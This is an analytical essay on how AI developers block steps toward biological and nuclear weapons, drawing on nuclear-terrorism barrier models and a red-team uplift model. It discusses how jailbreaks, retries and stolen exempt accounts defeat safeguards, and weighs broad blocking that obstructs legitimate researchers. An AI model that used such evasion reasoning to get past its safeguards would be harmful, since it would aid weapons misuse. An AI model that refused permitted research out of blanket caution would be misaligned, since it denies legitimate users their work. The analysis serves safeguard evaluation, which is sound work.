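Retries can defeat even a strong block. An attacker with 100 independent attempts at step A, instead of five, would have a 63% chance of getting past a block that stops 99% of attempts. A developer that relies on blocking one step therefore needs a near-perfect block or some way to limit attempts, such as banning accounts.

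All four of these conditions must hold. If they are independent and a developer is 90% sure of each, it should be only about 66% sure that its one block is enough.

### Twenty barriers to a nuclear bomb

Political scientists had a similar argument about whether terrorists could build and use a nuclear weapon. They published their lists of steps and their estimates, so readers can see how much the answer depends on how an analyst lays out the steps.

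The political scientist John Mueller, the best-known sceptic about nuclear terrorism, lists 20 barriers to what he considers the most likely plot in *Atomic Obsession* (2010), from finding poorly guarded material to setting off an untested device. If terrorists had a 50% chance of overcoming each barrier, which he considers absurdly generous, they would succeed once in 1,048,576 attempts. With a one-in-three chance at each, which he finds somewhat more realistic, they would succeed about once in 3.5 billion.

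Mueller calls the exercise tentative and perhaps only illustrative. Some barriers are related, but he argues that even if this made success a thousand times as likely, his lower estimate would rise only from one in 3.5 billion to one in 3.5 million. If terrorists had a 50% chance of overcoming each barrier, a hundred separate attempts would have about one chance in 10,000 of producing a success. He accepts that terrorists might instead steal a finished bomb or get one from a state, but thinks these routes are less likely to work.

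His result depends heavily on how finely he divides the plot. He points out that he could have split several of the 20 entries into two or three. Splitting one entry into three and giving each a 50% chance would make the whole plot four times less likely to succeed, even though the plot itself hadn't changed. An analyst who divides a plot into more steps has to give the individual steps higher chances to compensate, which a flat 50% doesn't do.

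Averages can also hide a few very capable groups. Suppose 99 groups in 100 have a 50% chance of passing each barrier, and the other has a 90% chance. A randomly chosen group would then succeed about once in 800 attempts, and practically all the risk would come from the capable group. Attackers with a universal jailbreak distort an average block rate in the same way.

In *On Nuclear Terrorism*, Levi (2007) draws a different lesson from the same list of difficulties. He proposes a broad defence that combines security for weapons and materials with law enforcement, intelligence and other tools. Potter writes in a review, *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, that the book neither exaggerates the threat nor dismisses it. According to Mueller, Levi regards nuclear terrorism as a real possibility and is wary of quantifying it because the problem is so complex and poorly understood.

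Levi gives one calculation, which Mueller repeats. A group with an 80% chance of passing each of ten barriers would complete the plot only about 10% of the time, and might decide that it wasn't worth trying. By the same arithmetic, if better policing and border checks lowered the chance at each barrier to 70%, the group would succeed less than 3% of the time, even though each measure was far from perfect.

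This is the best argument for putting moderate obstacles at every step, but it assumes that attackers get only one try at each. If Mueller's terrorists could try each of the 20 barriers five times, with a 50% chance each time, they would succeed about 53% of the time instead of about once in a million attempts. With the same five tries per step, Levi's group would succeed about 98% of the time even after the improvements.

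Nuclear terrorists rarely get to retry a failed step. A failed theft alerts the police, and Mueller notes that each foiled plot shows the authorities which gaps to close. The plotters may also lose their money or their lives. A chatbot attacker whose question is blocked loses almost nothing unless the block leads to a ban. Moderate blocks therefore add up across the steps of a chatbot workflow only if failed attempts set the attacker back. Otherwise, the developer needs strong blocks that together form a cut, meaning that every route to the weapon passes through at least one of them.

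### Attackers who choose their route

Mueller's main calculation follows one route. *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006), by Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, includes four ways for a group to get a weapon or the material for one, followed by two steps common to all four. Bunn offered the following figures as one plausible set.

| Way of getting a weapon or material | Share of attempts | Chance of success |
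|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% |
| Theft with help from insiders | 30% | 30% |
| Purchase on the black market | 30% | 20% |
| Supply by a state | 20% | 5% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives a 20% chance that a group gets what it needs in an attempt. The group then has a 40% chance of producing a working weapon and a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it, so 5.6% of attempts end in an attack. If two capable groups each have a 30% chance of trying in any year, Bunn calculates a 29% chance of an attack within ten years.

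A fairly small difference in the assumed chance of passing each barrier can account for the gap between 5.6% and one in a million. With twenty equal barriers, a chance of about 87% at each gives an overall success rate of 5.6%, while the 50% that Mueller assumed gives about one in a million. Few people could say with confidence which figure is closer for a typical step in a secret plot, yet the final estimates differ by a factor of more than 50,000.

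Bunn's model is more useful for comparing defences than for predicting an attack. Suppose the authorities completely blocked theft by insiders, the most productive route. If the groups that would have tried it gave up, 3.1% of attempts would succeed instead of 5.6%. But if every group switched to theft by outsiders or to the black market, which each work 20% of the time, the success rate would still be 5.6%. Halving the chance of producing a working weapon would halve the risk whichever route the groups chose.

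This seems to favour defending the shared steps, but Bunn recommends concentrating on the stockpiles, along with stronger counterterrorism. Governments know where the stockpiles are, but once material has gone missing, a small group could work on it in an ordinary workshop in almost any country. Even a step that every route shares is a poor place for a block if the defender can't find the people taking it.

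Defences can also work together. Bunn estimates that halving both the chance of getting the material and the chance of turning it into a weapon would reduce the ten-year risk from 29% to 8%. In another example, he removes 20% of the groups, makes the rest 40% less likely to succeed, and reports that the risk falls to 9.4%. But his own formula gives about 15%. He appears to have applied the 40% reduction to the yearly risk instead of the chance per attempt.

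The US government had more serious trouble with a far larger model, the one behind the Department of Homeland Security's first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, completed in 2006. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by risk using an event tree, a branching diagram that runs from the decision to attack to the consequences, with a probability at each branch. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted some results, and models much more detailed than the available data could support.

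Five members of the review committee explained their main objection in a separate paper, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They criticise the department for treating terrorists' decisions like earthquakes or equipment failures. Experts had estimated the chance that terrorists would choose a particular target or agent, and the model multiplied these small numbers together. The critics argue that the same method would have made the attacks of September 11, 2001 look insignificant, because any particular combination of target and weapon would have seemed improbable. But the attackers looked for the plan most likely to achieve their aims rather than picking one at random.

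The objection applies more to a terrorist group's choices, such as which target to attack, than to obstacles it can't overcome just by deciding to, such as getting its device to work. Most of Mueller's 20 barriers are obstacles of this kind, so multiplying the probabilities of overcoming them is more defensible than multiplying the probabilities of a group's decisions. His estimate still covers only one plot, and a group that found that plot hopeless could look for another.

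Suppose a developer is deciding which of ten routes to a weapon to block, and experts think attackers are equally likely to try each. Blocking nine of them perfectly could reduce the risk by close to zero, because an attacker who discovers the open route will take it. An estimate that held the experts' probabilities fixed would put the reduction at 90%. Parnell and colleagues recommend modelling the attacker's best response to each defence instead of asking experts to guess what attackers will do. In one of the three techniques they describe, the defender invests first, the attacker responds to what is visible, and the defender then reacts with whatever those investments have made available.

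Not every attacker can respond so well. A novice may know of only one route and be unable to judge whether another is better. An experienced group, or a novice with good advice, is closer to the attacker these critics have in mind.

### Why block more than the known bottlenecks

Blocking broadly helps if the developer has overlooked a route or misjudged a bottleneck. In the two-route example, blocking 93% of attempts at all five steps gives about the same completion rate as blocking 99% of attempts at A alone. The two policies differ if the developer has missed a third route, F and G, that avoids A, as in the last row of the table. The broad safeguard covers the whole subject, so it also blocks 93% of attempts at F and G.

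| What turns out to be true | 99% block on A alone | 93% block on every step |
|---|---|---|
| Every route needs A | 5% complete | 5% complete |
| A is in a textbook | 100% complete | 18% complete |
| A third route avoids A | 100% complete | 14% complete |

A developer that concentrated on A might do better than 99%. If it reached 99.9%, only 0.5% of attackers would finish when A was a true bottleneck. Even so, the broad policy would have the lower expected completion rate if there were more than about a 6% chance that A was in a textbook, so concentrating everything on A makes sense only if the developer is very confident that A is a bottleneck.

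These figures hold only if the steps fail independently. A universal jailbreak that worked on A would probably work on the others too, so the extra coverage would be worth little.

The critical steps can also change, because better equipment, commercial services or a more capable model could make the hardest step routine or make a previously impractical route the easiest one. Anthropic quotes the *International AI Safety Report 2025* as finding that advances in AI are lowering "some barriers" to chemical and biological weapons development. Anthropic also lists changes in how complex the route to a weapon is among the uncertainties it will keep under review.

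It is much less certain how fast these barriers are falling. In 2008, Parnell and colleagues already thought that small groups or even individuals could overcome the technical barriers to an effective biological attack. Yet in 2025, most of the novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial failed, which is a reason not to assume that every step has become easy.

### Why not block everything

The main argument for a narrow safeguard is that it blocks less legitimate work. The questions in a weapons project overlap with those in medicine, public health and basic biology. In the earlier example, blocking all five steps affected 25 times as many legitimate requests as blocking only B and D. Some of the blocked researchers would be working on defences against the same threats.

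Anthropic's own rules could be read as requiring protection against every path to harm, including unlikely ones that would be far harder to guard. In May 2025, Anthropic rejected that reading because it would have meant extremely restrictive measures with drawbacks out of proportion to their benefits. It focused on the most likely paths and acknowledged that its protection was weaker against other approaches to these weapons.

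To build its classifier guards, Anthropic sorted uses of its models into those it prohibited, those that might be acceptable but were relevant to its threat models, and those that were clearly acceptable. It then generated examples of all three and trained the guards on them. The difficult cases are in the middle group, where blocking more uses closes more of an attacker's possible routes but also obstructs more researchers. Anthropic called some false blocks inevitable but expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic.

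A narrow safeguard is also easier to make strong. The developer can write better training examples for a few critical questions than for an entire science, and its red teamers can test each one for longer. This focus is especially effective against retries. With five attempts, raising the block rate on step A from 99% to 99.9% cuts the completion rate by a factor of almost ten, while raising the block rate on every step from 50% to 60% leaves the completion rate above 90%.

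Anthropic has nevertheless moved towards broader blocking. In May 2025, it described its safeguards as blocking a narrow class of harmful information. The broad refusal lines it described in February 2026 may be compatible with this, since a safeguard can be broad within one dangerous subject and still affect few queries overall. Fable 5's near-total block on biology queries was a much bigger change.

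That change makes sense if the developer's main worry has shifted from novices to experts. A narrow block on the best-known route can stop a novice who has no alternative. An expert knows more routes, needs fewer answers and can find substitutes for those that are blocked, so the developer has to block more of the subject to get the same protection. The broader block also affects far more legitimate scientists.

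A reasonable compromise is to put the strongest blocks on the known cut that disrupts the fewest legitimate users, and a second layer on other steps that few of them need. In the earlier table's row for A, B and D, the second layer reduces the completion rate from 5% to 0.5% if A is a bottleneck, and still stops nine attackers in ten if they can find A in a textbook. The compromise does little against a route that nobody has thought of, which only broader coverage could block.

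### Exemptions for vetted users

Exempting trustworthy researchers lets a developer block broadly without stopping those researchers' work. Anthropic reviews applicants by hand, checking whether the organisation is legitimate, whether it has complied with Anthropic's policies, and how well it protects information. It exempts successful applicants from certain classifier actions and can withdraw an exemption if it finds misuse.

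The exemptions help established institutions most. Anthropic said the 2025 scheme was for organisations that already had a relationship with it and a record of complying with its policies. A new company, a student or a scientist without an institution would find it harder to meet those conditions and would remain subject to the broad block. A developer that counts false blocks only among its vetted customers would miss these users.

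Exempt accounts add another "or" to the diagram and, like a universal jailbreak, set a minimum completion rate. If 1% of attackers could obtain an account exempt from the guards at every step, blocking each of the five steps 99% of the time would still leave a completion rate of about 1.02%. The developer would then gain more from better vetting and account security than from stronger guards.

The risk of an exempt account being stolen grows with the number of exemptions. If each account independently had a one in 10,000 chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of losing at least one would be about 3% with 300 accounts and 63% with 10,000. The number of exemptions at Anthropic spans roughly this range. Many stolen accounts would go to ordinary criminals with no interest in weapons, and Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for stolen credentials from exempt organisations.

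A developer can limit the damage by exempting each customer only from the blocks that affect its work. If the safeguards block A, B and D, a laboratory working on B can be exempted from the block on B alone, and a thief who steals its account still has to get past the block on A. If the safeguards block only B and D, the same exemption opens the entire route through B and C. A second block on each route therefore also protects against mistakes in vetting.

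### Checking a secret list

Anthropic keeps its detailed threat models secret. This is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't tell whether its safeguards block at least one step on every route to a weapon. The public figures show only how well the safeguards block certain questions.

Independent testing of the product can't fill this gap. An outsider could see which sensitive questions the model refuses, but would still need to know every route to interpret the results. Asking enough of those questions might also get the tester banned. The experts Anthropic consulted make an obvious omission less likely, but helping to draw up a list is a different task from looking for routes it misses.

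The nuclear debate was easier to have. Mueller printed all 20 barriers, and Bunn invited readers who disagreed with his numbers to put in their own, so anyone can find where the two differ.

The review of the bioterrorism assessment is a better model for a developer that must keep details secret. The assessment was classified, but the Department of Homeland Security commissioned the review and promised to adopt every recommendation that was credible, substantiated and actionable. The committee examined the details, interviewed the people who did the assessment, and published its criticisms without giving attackers instructions. An AI developer could show its list of blocked steps to a few cleared biosecurity experts and ask them to look for a route that remains unblocked. The experts could then publish whether they found one, and whether the developer closed it, without naming any steps.

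## How can workflow results be turned into an estimate of risk removed?

A developer that has blocked every known route to a weapon still has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model. Clymer and colleagues published the most complete worked method for this in May 2025. They measure how long the safeguards delay an attacker, then estimate how many attackers would give up as a result. The developer in their example wants to show that its model adds less expected harm than a chosen limit. AISI, which helped to develop the method, presents it as one concrete approach and expects developers to adapt it.

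The attacker in this method is a novice who works alone and has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the person spends more than two weeks on it. A developer worried about skilled groups would need a separate analysis.

### Timing the red team

Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the project, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would produce. They keep the set from the safeguards' developers, who might otherwise tune the safeguards to it. If the real requests are too sensitive to show to red teamers, the developer can substitute safer ones, but must then show that the safeguards treat both kinds equally strictly.

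Red teamers try to get the requests answered while the developer records how much time they spend. They may reword a request, split it up, or combine answers from several conversations. They may also use anything a novice could, including jailbreaks sold on black markets. A grader scores each submission from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the model would give without safeguards. The result for each red teamer is a curve of time spent against requests fulfilled.

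Small design choices can change the curve. The most realistic test would penalise every wrong submission, because acting on a wrong answer would set a real project back. Clymer and colleagues choose an easier version, in which red teamers can submit an answer every five minutes without penalty and see the score. The recorded times should therefore be shorter than a real attacker's, which makes the estimate conservative. Financial incentives can also affect the results. A contractor who owned shares in the company could lose money by finding a jailbreak that delayed a release, so Clymer and colleagues recommend hiring people without such a stake and paying them a bonus for success.

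### Bans and patches as lost time

During the main test, the developer tells red teamers when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. It doesn't actually ban them, because they would then spend much of the test opening new accounts. A separate red team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't try.

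Bans can delay an attacker far more than the blocks themselves. At a 95% block rate, an attacker makes 20 attempts on average for each answer, and 19 of them are blocked. At five minutes an attempt, that takes 100 minutes. If 1% of blocks also lead to a ban and a new account takes five days to obtain, the attacker gets 0.19 bans per answer on average, which adds almost a full day. If a new account took only an hour, the bans would add about 11 minutes.

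The method treats a ban as lost time, which fits the operator who returned to Claude within days of Anthropic's ban. But an arrest ends the project, so the method leaves out much of the benefit that Greenblatt hoped to get from reporting attackers to the police.

Clymer and colleagues also suppose that the developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. A red teamer with a universal jailbreak could get the whole set answered before the next update, whereas a novice might need only three answers a day. To make the test comparable to a novice's use, the developer also updates the safeguards whenever a red teamer has obtained three answers. A developer that took two weeks to fix a jailbreak would have to let red teamers obtain 42 answers before updating. That is a more realistic test for a company like Anthropic, whose fixes have taken longer than it hoped.

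### From time to risk

The next step combines the red-team results with other estimates in what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model.

| Symbol | Meaning | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Expected number of attempts a year | Threat experts |
| *D* | Expected damage from a successful attempt | Threat experts |
| *t* | Time a person invests in an attempt | – |
| *f*(*t*) | How willingness to invest time is distributed among attackers | Threat experts |
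| *p*ₙₒₙₑ(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* without the model | Threat experts |
| *p*ₚᵣₑ(*t*) | The same chance with the model but no safeguards | Threat experts, using capability tests |
| *p*ₚₒₛₜ(*t*) | The same chance with the model and its safeguards | Calculated |
| *Q* | Harmful requests a novice makes per day without safeguards | Threat experts, using capability tests |
| *r* | Number of requests fulfilled | – |
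| *E*(*r*) | Total time spent evading safeguards to get *r* requests fulfilled | Red team |

In each situation,

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The integral is the chance of success averaged over the time people will invest. To find the harm the model adds, the developer subtracts the risk calculated with *p*ₙₒₙₑ from the risk calculated with *p*ₚₒₛₜ. Clymer and colleagues print *p*ₚᵣₑ in their equation for the world without the model, but by their own definitions it should be *p*ₙₒₙₑ. With *p*ₚᵣₑ, the calculation would compare a safeguarded model with an unsafeguarded one, so any safeguard that slowed attackers would make the world appear safer with the model than without it.

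Nobody has to measure *p*ₚₒₛₜ directly, because it follows from

*p*ₚₒₛₜ(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*ₚᵣₑ(*r*/*Q*).

Without safeguards, making *r* requests takes *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards, the same requests take *E*(*r*) days longer and leave the attacker equally far along.

Suppose a person can make *Q* = 3 requests a day and is willing to spend 30 days. Without safeguards, they can make 90 requests. If evading the safeguards takes one extra day per request, the number of requests the model fulfils, *r*, satisfies *r*/3 + *r* = 30, so *r* is about 22. The person then has the same chance of success as after 7.5 days of access without safeguards. If they instead find a universal jailbreak, which takes five days once, they have 25 days left for 75 requests, and their chance of success is the same as after 25 days without safeguards.

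### How long people keep trying

To estimate how many attackers would give up because of the lost time, the developer needs *f*(*t*), which nobody can observe directly. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates a very similar quantity from terrorist case studies and a survey of experts and forecasters. Among people who would spend at least a month trying to build a biological weapon, he thinks about 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six months, 8% for a year and 4% for two years. The share roughly halves each time the duration doubles. His range for the one-year figure is 2% to 30%.

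We can put his central figures into the uplift model with some invented ones. Suppose success takes exactly 90 days with free access to the model and 360 days without it, and everyone who lasts long enough succeeds. Someone makes an attempt once every ten years on average, and a success kills 100,000 people. At three requests a day, the attacker needs 270 answers.

| Situation | Days needed | Share who last that long | Expected deaths a year | Added by the model |
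|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 360 | 8% | 800 | – |
| Model without safeguards | 90 | 32% | 3,200 | 2,400 |
| Safeguards cost half a day per request | 225 | 12.8% | 1,280 | 480 |
| Safeguards cost one day per request | 360 | 8% | 800 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreak costs five days once | 95 | 30.3% | 3,030 | 2,230 |

Safeguards that delay an attacker by half a day per request remove 80% of the added risk. At one day per request they remove all of it, because using the model is then no faster than working without it. Longer delays remove no more risk, since a sensible attacker would stop using the model. The equation assumes that the attacker keeps jailbreaking, so for longer delays it gives a negative added risk, which the developer should treat as zero.

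The number of attempts and the damage cancel out when calculating that 80%, so a developer can estimate the share of added risk removed without knowing how many attackers there are or how many people they would kill. In this example, the share also changes little with how long attackers persevere. People in Righetti's survey expected attackers to give up sooner, with about 35% lasting three months and 5% lasting a year. With those figures, the half-day safeguard removes about 82% of the added risk.

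The baseline matters more. If the attacker would need two years instead of one without the model, the half-day safeguard removes only 69%. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts are concerned that variable biological data and tacit knowledge make credible baselines hard to set.

### What 50 hours of red teaming might mean

Few red teamers will work through 270 requests, so the developer has to extrapolate the curve. Anthropic's public challenge shows how much depends on the extrapolation, although it didn't measure *E*(*r*) for a real project. Its winners needed about 50 hours on average for eight questions. With eight-hour days and the other assumptions from the table, these figures support at least three estimates.

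| What happens after the eighth question | Total delay for 270 answers | Added risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| The method works on everything | 6 days | 9% |
| Each further question takes 3 hours | 105 days | 72% |
| Each further question takes as long as the first eight did on average | 211 days | 93% |

The eighth question took every winner at least three more hours. A developer would learn more by paying successful red teamers to continue than by recruiting others to repeat the first eight questions. Clymer and colleagues prefer testing throughout the model's release, perhaps through a bounty, partly because extrapolation is so difficult.

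### When a jailbreak appears after release

Continued testing also matters because safeguards can fail suddenly. Clymer and colleagues simulate many releases in which novices start projects at random times and a universal jailbreak later becomes available to all of them. Novices already working on a project keep their progress and then advance as fast as users who face no safeguards.

In the example, risk crosses the limit three months after the jailbreak appears. The developer has promised to respond within one month of spotting the danger, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the model. The parameters are illustrative, and the one-month response time is an arbitrary stand-in for whatever a developer can achieve.

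The delay exists because attackers still have to finish their projects after a jailbreak gives them answers. In the 90-day example, someone who had spent 180 days working against a one-day-per-request safeguard would have made 45 days' worth of progress and would need another 45 days once the jailbreak appeared. Someone starting from scratch would need 90. If a more capable model let people with unrestricted access finish in ten days, both could finish within the month allowed for a response. Clymer and colleagues accept that one month would be too slow for such a threat and leave the problem open.

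The developer also has to notice the failure, and if the delay is three months and the response takes one, that leaves two months to do so. Anthropic left contractor platforms without biological guards for eleven months.

The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how often people attempt an attack. This could understate the risk, because a widely publicised jailbreak might encourage more people to try. However, the printed outline of the program seems to mistakenly count an attacker's earlier progress twice once the jailbreak appears. If the program that produced the three-month figure does the same, it overstates the risk and makes the delay look too short.

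### Requests that attackers can skip

The uplift model assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order whether or not there are safeguards. But an attacker who loses a day on every request has good reason to make fewer requests. If 240 of the 270 answers are just as quick to find elsewhere, the attacker loses 30 days instead of 270 and finishes in 120 days. About 24% of people would be willing to spend that long. In that case, the safeguard removes only a third of the added risk, although it had seemed to remove all of it.

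Clymer and colleagues concede that their safety case is difficult to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. If the attacker needed only five answers from the model, a safeguard that adds a day to each request would remove no more risk than the table shows for a universal jailbreak. This is a serious limitation if the main threat is a trained scientist stuck on one or two steps.

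They also assume a fixed number of useful requests per day, *Q*, and recommend setting it at an upper bound to be cautious. But if experts have estimated *p*ₚᵣₑ separately, a high *Q* makes their equation less cautious, because the same progress requires more requests and so more jailbreaking. At one day of evasion per request, a person with 30 days gets the equivalent of 15 days of free access if *Q* is one, 7.5 days if it is three, and only 3 days if it is nine. A low *Q* is therefore the cautious choice here, whereas a high *Q* is cautious when the developer decides how many answers a red teamer may obtain before an update. Agents could lower *Q* considerably, because a single instruction can replace many questions.

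### Harm that doesn't depend on time

For cyberattacks at least, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives a reason to doubt the uplift model's assumption that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes. The researchers built nine risk models and estimated how AI affected the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack. AI increased risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor was the main cause. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

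For biological weapons, Righetti assumes that some people would be more willing to try if they knew AI had improved their chances. Attempts could rise even when the safeguards work. In the example with one day of delay per request, the model helps nobody and adds no risk directly. But if publicity about AI doubled the number of attempts, expected deaths would still rise from 800 to 1,600 a year.

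Estimators could allow for such errors by choosing values that overstate the risk, but Clymer and colleagues warn that too much caution could amount to "crying wolf". If each of six assumptions doubled the estimate, the result would be 64 times too high, and a developer might needlessly withhold a useful model.

### How much risk there is to remove

Removing 80% of the added risk may or may not be enough, depending on how large that risk was. Righetti, who works at the research organisation GovAI, estimates its size for attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people. He multiplies six quantities:

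- the number of people with a given education and enough money
- the share of them who could do the laboratory work
- the share of those who could also overcome practical obstacles such as avoiding detection
- the share of capable people who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack causes an epidemic killing at least 10,000 people
- the expected number of deaths in such an epidemic.

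He makes separate estimates for biologists with laboratory doctorates, science graduates and everyone else. Without help from advanced AI, he puts the chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year, with about 2,000 expected deaths. He then supposes that AI enables another 10% of science graduates to complete a demanding laboratory task within three months and helps them produce satisfactory attack plans. With no safeguards, the chance rises to about 1% a year and expected deaths to 14,000. He values the additional deaths at about $100 billion a year, which he says would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

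These figures are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the chance with AI runs from 0.15% to 13% a year. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed his work, and their median estimates were that the chance rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. In its online summary of the report, GovAI attributes these lower figures to Righetti himself, along with an estimate of about 10,000 expected deaths a year.

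It is also unclear whether AI has reached the level he describes. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, the completion rate was 6.6% without models, and the upper end of the 95% interval would put it at about 17% with them, so a ten-point increase is only just within the interval. But the trial's tasks were different, and newer models may help more.

Righetti's calculation can also show how much risk a safety case limited to novices leaves out. On his central figures, biologists with doctorates account for roughly three-quarters of the risk without AI, but only about a fifth once AI helps everyone. If safeguards cancelled all the help to science graduates and the general public but none of the help to biologists, the yearly chance would fall from about 1.1% to 0.27%, removing about 88% of the increase due to AI. That makes novices a sensible priority. But Righetti assumes that AI only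 doubles the biologists' success in the laboratory. If newer models helped experts more than that, safeguards aimed at novices would remove a smaller share of the increase.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a simpler conversion. For each route to harm, it multiplies the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the harm expected without AI. A single multiplier accounts for how the developer releases the model. It is 1 for public access through the developer's own service, lower for restricted access, and can be higher than 1 for a model anyone can download. The multiplier should apply only to the added harm. In the earlier example, multiplying all 3,200 deaths by 0.2 would give 640, fewer than the 800 expected with no model. A multiplier is easier to use than a curve of evasion times, but someone still has to justify its value, which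 red-team results don't supply directly.

### Figures a developer would need to publish

No major developer appears to have published an estimate of risk built from evasion times in this way. To check one, outsiders would need evidence from trials with people as well as from red teaming. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing people working alone, the model working alone, and people using the model. They want researchers to register their plans in advance, through a secure process where necessary, and to recruit enough people for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. A developer that claims its model gives no uplift should have to show that any effect lies within a stated limit, not just that the result wasn't statistically significant.

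Trials can measure large effects more easily than the small ones that remain after safeguards. In the earlier example, the model raised the share of people who succeed from 8% to 32%. By a standard approximation, detecting that difference with 95% probability requires about 66 people per group. With the half-day safeguard, the share was 12.8%, and detecting that smaller difference from 8% requires about 1,050 people per group. Red-team times are therefore likely to remain the main evidence about safeguards, with trials used to check the estimates of larger effects on which that evidence relies.

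| Figure to publish | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Number of test requests at each stage, and how experts chose them | Whether the test covers the whole workflow |
| Time against requests fulfilled for every red teamer, including those who failed | How quickly one discovery leads to more answers |
| Blocked attempts per ban, and days needed to return | How much time enforcement costs an attacker |
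| Success without the model, with free access and with safeguards, with sample sizes and intervals | The baseline and the uplift |
| Number of answers a novice needs from the model and can use per day | Whether delay per request adds up to much |
| Longest time a universal jailbreak worked, with the time taken to notice and fix it | Whether the developer can respond quickly enough |
| Traffic that bypassed the guards, and number of exempt accounts | Whether attackers face the safeguards that the developer tested |
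| False blocks for each group of legitimate users | What the reduction in risk costs other people |
| Assumed number of attempts, damage per success and acceptable limit | Whether the remaining risk is low enough |

The row on false blocks reflects the trade-off between a biology assistant's usefulness and its risk, which *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) discusses. The figures in the last row may be too speculative or sensitive to publish in full. A developer could withhold them and still publish the share of added risk removed, as long as it also published the baseline and the evasion times.

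Anthropic has already disclosed some of the figures listed in the table, including the average time its challenge winners needed, the number of exempt users and a false-block rate. It does not seem to have disclosed how long each further answer takes once a red teamer has a working jailbreak, or how long an ordinary person needs to regain access after a ban. Those two figures would greatly improve an outside estimate.
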